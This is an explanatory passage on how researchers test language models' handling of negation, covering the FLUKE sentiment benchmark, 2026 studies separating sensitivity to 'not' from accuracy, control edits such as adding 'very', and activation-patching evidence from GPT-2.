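Most of the classifiers in the earlier tests were small networks fine-tuned on labelled sentences. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can classify a sentence without such training if the user gives it an instruction such as "Classify the sentiment of the given text". Testers can run minimal pairs on these models too. Recent experiments, mostly on questions about facts, have found that a model can react to "not" in the right direction almost every time and still give the wrong answer about half the time.

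### How FLUKE edits a sentence

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) takes existing test data for six language tasks and changes one linguistic feature at a time. The features, which include negation, range from spelling and punctuation to dialect. The original sentences for sentiment came from SST-2.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the edits from prompts that described each change. The negation edits came in five kinds:

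| Kind of negation | "afraid of the robots" becomes |
|---|---|
| Verbal | not afraid of the robots |
| Absolute | afraid of none of the robots |
| Approximate | seldom afraid of the robots |
| Lexical | fearless of the robots |
| Double | not unafraid of the robots |

The team discarded edits that changed more of the text than expected. They measured the change by Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

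Paid annotators then checked the remaining edits in two rounds, with four people per sentence. In the first round, they judged whether the edited text contained the intended change and still read fluently. About 73% of the negation edits passed. In the second round, annotators saw only the edited sentence and chose "positive", "negative" or "neutral". The majority choice became the new label, and the team dropped the sentences that annotators called neutral.

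The second round matters because the sentiment changed in only 53% of the negated sentences. A double negation usually leaves the opinion roughly unchanged, and a "not" can apply to a plot detail. A program that flipped the label after every negation would have been wrong almost half the time. Khurana and colleagues discarded their automatic insertions because of this fault.

Some of the new labels are still open to dispute. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.54 for this round. The annotators' instructions gave "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of a negative sentence, while calling its sentiment "a bit vague". Dropping the neutral sentences avoids the argument over whether "not bad" is praise, but it also limits the results to negations that readers could label positive or negative.

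### Sentiment under negation, from BERT to GPT-5

Otmakhova and colleagues score a model by how often an edit changes whether its answer is correct:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |m − o|

N is the number of pairs. For each pair, o is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the same for the edited version. U is therefore the break rate of the 2017 contest, the percentage of pairs in which the model gets exactly one sentence right. Pair accuracy can be no higher than 100 − U, because U leaves out pairs in which the model gets both sentences wrong.

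The team fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on SST-2, and gave the five larger models only an instruction to answer 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The table shows U for negation and the average U over FLUKE's 17 kinds of edit. Each negation percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 96.

| Model | Failed pairs out of 96 | U, negation (%) | U, average of all edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
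| BERT | 22 | 22.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 20.8 | 7.6 |
| T5 | 24 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 17 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 17.7 | 4.4 |

All five large models did better than all three fine-tuned ones, but GPT-5 failed on only six fewer pairs than BERT. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 10.5% to 25.4% for GPT-5 and 15.6% to 32.3% for BERT, so 96 pairs are too few to measure the gap well.

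All of these models respond to negation. A model that gave the same answer to both sentences of every pair would fail every pair whose label changed and have a U of about 53%. If that share applies to the 96 pairs, the label changed in about 51 of them. GPT-5 failed 16 pairs, so it changed its answer in at least 35 of those 51, or 69%. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 16 failures may be pairs where GPT-5 changed its answer but the label stayed the same. The published score does not separate the two kinds of failure.

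Negation was still the hardest edit for GPT-5, with a U of 16.7% compared with an average of 2.8% on the other 16 edits. The model ran at a setting that makes its answers slightly random, but this can explain very little of the 16.7%, since its U was 0% for edits to spelling and capital letters.

### Whether the remaining failures are the models' fault

The five large models differ a good deal in age and ability, yet each failed 15 to 17 pairs. Many of these failures may come from doubtful labels, which a better model would also "fail". The results on school mathematics problems, which have objectively right answers, fit this explanation. When a negation changed a problem's premises, GPT-4o had a U of 15.0% and GPT-5 had 7.0%, whereas both had 16.7% on sentiment.

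The evidence is mixed, though. GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4o at following negated instructions, such as a request for more than ten capitalized words instead of fewer than ten, although a program can check those answers too.

Otmakhova and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 that someone had modified the text to contain negation, but its U on sentiment stayed the same. If GPT-5 had overlooked the negators, the warning should have helped, so this is a little more consistent with disagreement over labels. Reading the failed pairs would settle much of the question, and the team has published a dashboard that shows the models' outputs on original and edited sentences. If the large models all fail on the same dozen sentences, their labels are the first thing to check.

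GPT-4o also wrote the test, which could have given it an advantage, but none was visible. Its U was between those of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Across FLUKE's tests, the team found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o wrote a type of edit and how well it handled that edit.

### Simple negation, degree words and newer models

FLUKE does not report a separate score for each kind of negation, so it has no score for simple sentences like "The food is not good". DistilBERT, a far weaker model, made almost no mistakes on "This book is not awful" in the SynthEval tests, so large models probably have little trouble with such sentences. Their failures in FLUKE more likely come from longer reviews, approximate negators like "seldom" and double negations.

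FLUKE has no test that adds "very" or "slightly". The closest one adds a word of judgement, as in "She coldly turns her down", which introduces a new opinion rather than strengthening an existing one as "very" does. GPT-5's U on this test was 11.0%, against 19.0% for BERT.

Large models make degree words easier to test, because a tester can ask them to rate how positive a sentence is from 0 to 100 instead of giving it a label. The rating for "very good" should be higher than the rating for "good".

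OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, including GPT-5.6 Luna. A negation study from October 2026 tested Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but on facts, logic and images rather than sentiment. Its results are easier to understand if we distinguish reacting to a negator from answering correctly.

### Accuracy and sensitivity as separate measures

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models with roughly seven billion parameters each. These were base models, which have learned only to predict the next word and have had no further training to follow instructions. The test used pairs of unfinished sentences like this one:

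- Affirmative: "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", which "frog" completes correctly
- Negated: "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which "dog" completes correctly

The team wrote 81 pairs of factual questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double the number to 162, and worded each pair four ways, for a total of 648 pairs.

A language model gives a raw score to every word that could come next. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, just as it does for a sentiment classifier's labels. For a prompt P, the difference between the scores of two candidate words is

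Δ(P; dog, frog) = score of "dog" after P − score of "frog" after P

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is positive when "dog" is more likely than "frog". Zhou and colleagues defined three measures from it, where n is the number of pairs:

affirmative accuracy = #(pairs where Δ(affirmative; dog, frog) < 0) / n

negated accuracy = #(pairs where Δ(negated; dog, frog) > 0) / n

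sensitivity = #(pairs where Δ(negated; dog, frog) > Δ(affirmative; dog, frog)) / n

Sensitivity is the direction rate calculated from raw scores, with a threshold of zero. It measures whether "not" made "dog" more likely relative to "frog", even if "frog" remained the more likely word.

Suppose Δ is −6 after the affirmative prompt and −1 after the negated one. The odds of "dog" against "frog" have risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong because −1 is below zero.

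The results below are percentages. The last column is the sensitivity minus the negated accuracy. This is the smallest possible share of pairs in which the model moved in the right direction but still ranked the wrong word higher.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Right direction, wrong answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 46.9 |
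| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 47.8 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 49.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 43.8 |

The models nearly always respond to "not", but in more than a third of the pairs the response is too weak to change which of the two words ranks higher. Sensitivity alone would therefore make their handling of negation look almost perfect, while negated accuracy alone might make it look as if they ignore "not" and guess.

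The accuracy figures have a weakness because the test compares only two endings for each sentence. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has thousands of correct endings, but the test compares only "dog" with "frog". A model whose most probable ending is "mammal" would complete the sentence correctly but fail the test if it ranked "frog" above "dog". Zhou and colleagues partly dealt with this by averaging the scores of several correct and several incorrect words. Negated accuracy then rose to between 52.8% and 64.2%, still far below affirmative accuracy.

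The sensitivity figures also have a weakness. The affirmative prompts contain "indeed", which may itself make "frog" more likely, so some of the difference between the two prompts could come from "indeed" instead of "not". A third version with neither word would separate the two effects.

### Newer models that repeat the ruled-out answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired questions with their negated versions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took questions on facts, logical reasoning and images from six existing benchmarks and negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". After automatic checks, they had 105,048 pairs.

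They counted only the questions a model had originally answered correctly, and measured how often its answer changed when they added the negation. A model fails if it answers "Madrid" to both the original question and the negated one.

| Model | Repeated the original answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 |
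| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 |

The two commercial models were no better than the best open one. When models changed their answer, they usually gave one of the right kind, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it.

Few people would ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and someone who heard that one might assume it was a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that they were natural. Models may therefore have repeated some answers because they had learned to correct people's mistakes.

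Both 2026 studies test facts and completions, not sentiment, and the tasks differ in important ways. When a question asks what is not the capital of Spain, a fact the model already learned competes with the "not". "The food is not good" has no such competing fact, and it is an ordinary thing to write. A sentiment classifier also has only one or two other labels to choose from, whereas the question about Spain requires the model to come up with its own answer. GPT-5 kept the same answer in at most 31% of the FLUKE pairs whose sentiment had changed, which is lower than any rate in the table, although the tasks and models are too different for a strict comparison.

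The finding that confidence makes a model more likely to ignore a negator could be checked on sentiment. If it holds, a classifier should make more mistakes on "I don't think the film was brilliant" than on "I don't think the film was good", because it is more confident about the first sentence than the second when the negator is removed. A tester could run both sentences with the same list of negators.

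Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to change its answer when a question is negated, and their results suggest a risk in retraining a sentiment classifier on negation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.8% on the kind of question used in training, but about 92% of the answers within each category were then the same, as if the model replied "Paris" to every negated question about a capital. Their own method, which made a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer, reached 96.6% and kept most of the variety. On the five benchmarks left out of training, it raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 85.0%.

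### The wording of the instruction

Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a large language model receives an instruction along with the sentence, and its answers can depend on how the tester words that instruction. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short reasoning problems with yes-or-no answers. One problem begins "Savir is probably going to be at the party", and the model must answer whether it is true that he might be there.

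Hasan and colleagues negated the questions in several ways, for example with "incorrect" or with "not correct". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same literal meaning. Some of this variation may be reasonable. In conversation, "Is it not correct that he might be there?" invites the answer "yes" from someone who agrees that he might, although a literal reading requires "no". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that such wording can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. This is a reason to keep negation out of the instruction in sentiment tests and to try more than one wording. FLUKE's sentiment results all come from a single instruction.

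Hasan and colleagues also found that most models leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the problem. To expose this, they report a competence floor:

competence floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

A model that always says "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing.

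The same measure works for sentiment, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no". On SynthEval's "I don't think this book is …" sentences, DistilBERT had an average accuracy of 73% but a floor of only 46.92%. The floor shows the model's lean towards "negative" more clearly than the average does.

### When "very" changes the answer as much as "not"

A model may react strongly to a negator for reasons that have little to do with negation. In 2022, Gubelmann and Handschuh published a test for masked language models, which predict a hidden word. In one example, Jessica "doesn't like to sail", and the next sentence is "However, she does like to" followed by a blank. A model that fills the blank with "sail" has missed the negation. In the affirmative version, the person tries to sail as often as possible, so "sail" is a sensible answer. A model that repeats the verb less often after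 the negated sentence therefore appears to understand negation.

In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023) repeated part of this experiment, using only versions without "however" or "so". They varied whether the second sentence contained "does", "really" or both. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model repeated the verb.

| Words added to the second sentence | RoBERTa-large, affirmative → negated | Drop | BERT-large, affirmative → negated | Drop |
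|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.2 → 27.3 | 16.9 | 24.6 → 3.3 | 21.3 |
| does | 31.8 → 25.1 | 6.7 | 91.8 → 58.3 | 33.5 |
| really | 94.1 → 25.3 | 68.8 | 99.6 → 73.6 | 26.0 |
| really does | 99.8 → 55.9 | 43.9 | 100 → 96.3 | 3.7 |

The negation was the same in every row, but the drop ranged from 6.7 to 68.8 points for RoBERTa-large and from 3.7 to 33.5 for BERT-large. Either model could look more sensitive to negation than the other, depending on which row a tester chose.

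The test had two further faults. The affirmative and negated versions differed in more than the negation, so they were not minimal pairs. In the "does" row, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in only 31.8% of the affirmative cases. In the other 68.2%, it would probably have used a different word with or without a negation, so using a different word after "doesn't like to" doesn't show that it responded to the negation.

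Kletz and colleagues built a stricter version, in which the first sentence describes someone who likes to do something and the second says that the person is happy to do it, with the verb left blank. For each model, they kept only the examples in which the model repeated the first sentence's verb, so the repetition rate started at 100%. They then added a negation to the first sentence, the second or both. As a control, they added "very" to the second sentence, which gives no reason to change the verb. The table shows how many percentage points the repetition rate fell.

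| Change | Expected drop | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't" in the first sentence | large | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "isn't" in the second sentence | large | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| negation in both | small | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very" in the second sentence | small | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-large's drop of 44.7 points after "isn't" is not good evidence of sensitivity to negation, because "very" caused a drop of 42.9. BERT-base reacted far more to "very" than to "isn't". Only RoBERTa-large had clearly larger drops for a single negation than for "very", and Kletz and colleagues concluded that it alone behaves roughly as it should. But it stopped repeating the verb in 43.5% of the cases with two negations, where repetition would have been natural.

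A sentiment test can use the same control. Alongside "The food is good" and "The food is not good", it needs a sentence with an added word that should not change the sentiment, such as "The food here is good". If "here" moves the probability nearly as far as "not", a high reaction rate mostly shows that the classifier is unstable. FLUKE's punctuation edits serve as a similar control. GPT-5's U is 1.0% on them and 16.7% on negation, so its answers don't change with every small edit.

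### What evidence from inside a model adds

An output test can show that a model reacts to "not" but still gets the answer wrong, though it can't show why. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which uses a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier words. Zhou and colleagues switched off most of the attention in the later layers at the last word of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by between 7.8 and 20.7 points, while accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. So part of the problem is that later layers boost the ruled-out answer again after earlier ones have begun to account for "not". The gains are somewhat overstated because the team chose the best starting layer for each model using the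 same prompts. Even with this change, about a third of the negated answers were wrong.

Yoon and colleagues found a different weakness in Gemma 3 12B. One component that helps retrieve the original answer normally gives 36% to 38% of its attention to words like "Spain". Under negation, this fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. The model responded internally to "not" in both groups, but more weakly when it failed to change its answer.

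The closest evidence on sentiment itself comes from GPT-2, an old and small model. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied its 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, using 8,000 pairs of sentences that differ in negation, degree words, sarcasm and other features. He trained a simple classifier to read sentiment from the last layer, and it got 95% of its validation sentences right. He then used activation patching, which copies one layer's internal values from one sentence of a pair into the model's processing of the other. If the predicted sentiment changes a lot, that layer matters for the difference between the two sentences.

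| Change within the pair | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| "nice" to "not nice" | 11 |
| "was quite outstanding" to "wasn't quite outstanding" | 11 |
| "incredibly pleasant" to "a bit pleasant" | 2 |
| "extremely spectacular" to "only slightly spectacular" | 1 |
| "utterly very adequate" to "just adequate" | 11 |

Hatua had expected GPT-2's middle layers to combine modifiers with the words they modify, but no kind of pair had its largest effect there. He concluded that the model handles most effects of context, including negation and intensifiers, through one shared process in its last layers.

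That conclusion is shaky because the sentiment classifier reads its answer from the last layer. Copying that layer's numbers comes close to copying the answer, so a large effect is expected there whatever the sentences contain. Some of the counts also conflict. The study reports that seven kinds of pair had their largest effect in layers 0 to 2, but that 13 of 15 kinds had nearly the same top three layers, 9 to 11. Both can be true only if the two rankings use different measures. The study also lists only 14 sentence types, not 15.

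Hatua also does not report accuracy for each kind of pair. A large patching effect for "not nice" shows that the difference between "nice" and "not nice" affects GPT-2's output, but GPT-2 could still give the sentence with "not" the wrong label. Patching results therefore need an ordinary output test as well.

Patching, combined with checking a classifier's answers, can separate faults that produce the same wrong label. Suppose two classifiers both label "I can't say I liked the food" positive. If patching shows that "can't say" has no effect at any layer of one classifier, the developer might look for more varied negators to train on. If the other classifier responds to the phrase in its middle layers but loses the effect later, it already has some ability to process the negation, and training on more examples of the same phrase may not help much. Patching requires access to a model's internal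 activations, so outsiders testing GPT-5 or a commercial sentiment service have to rely on its answers.
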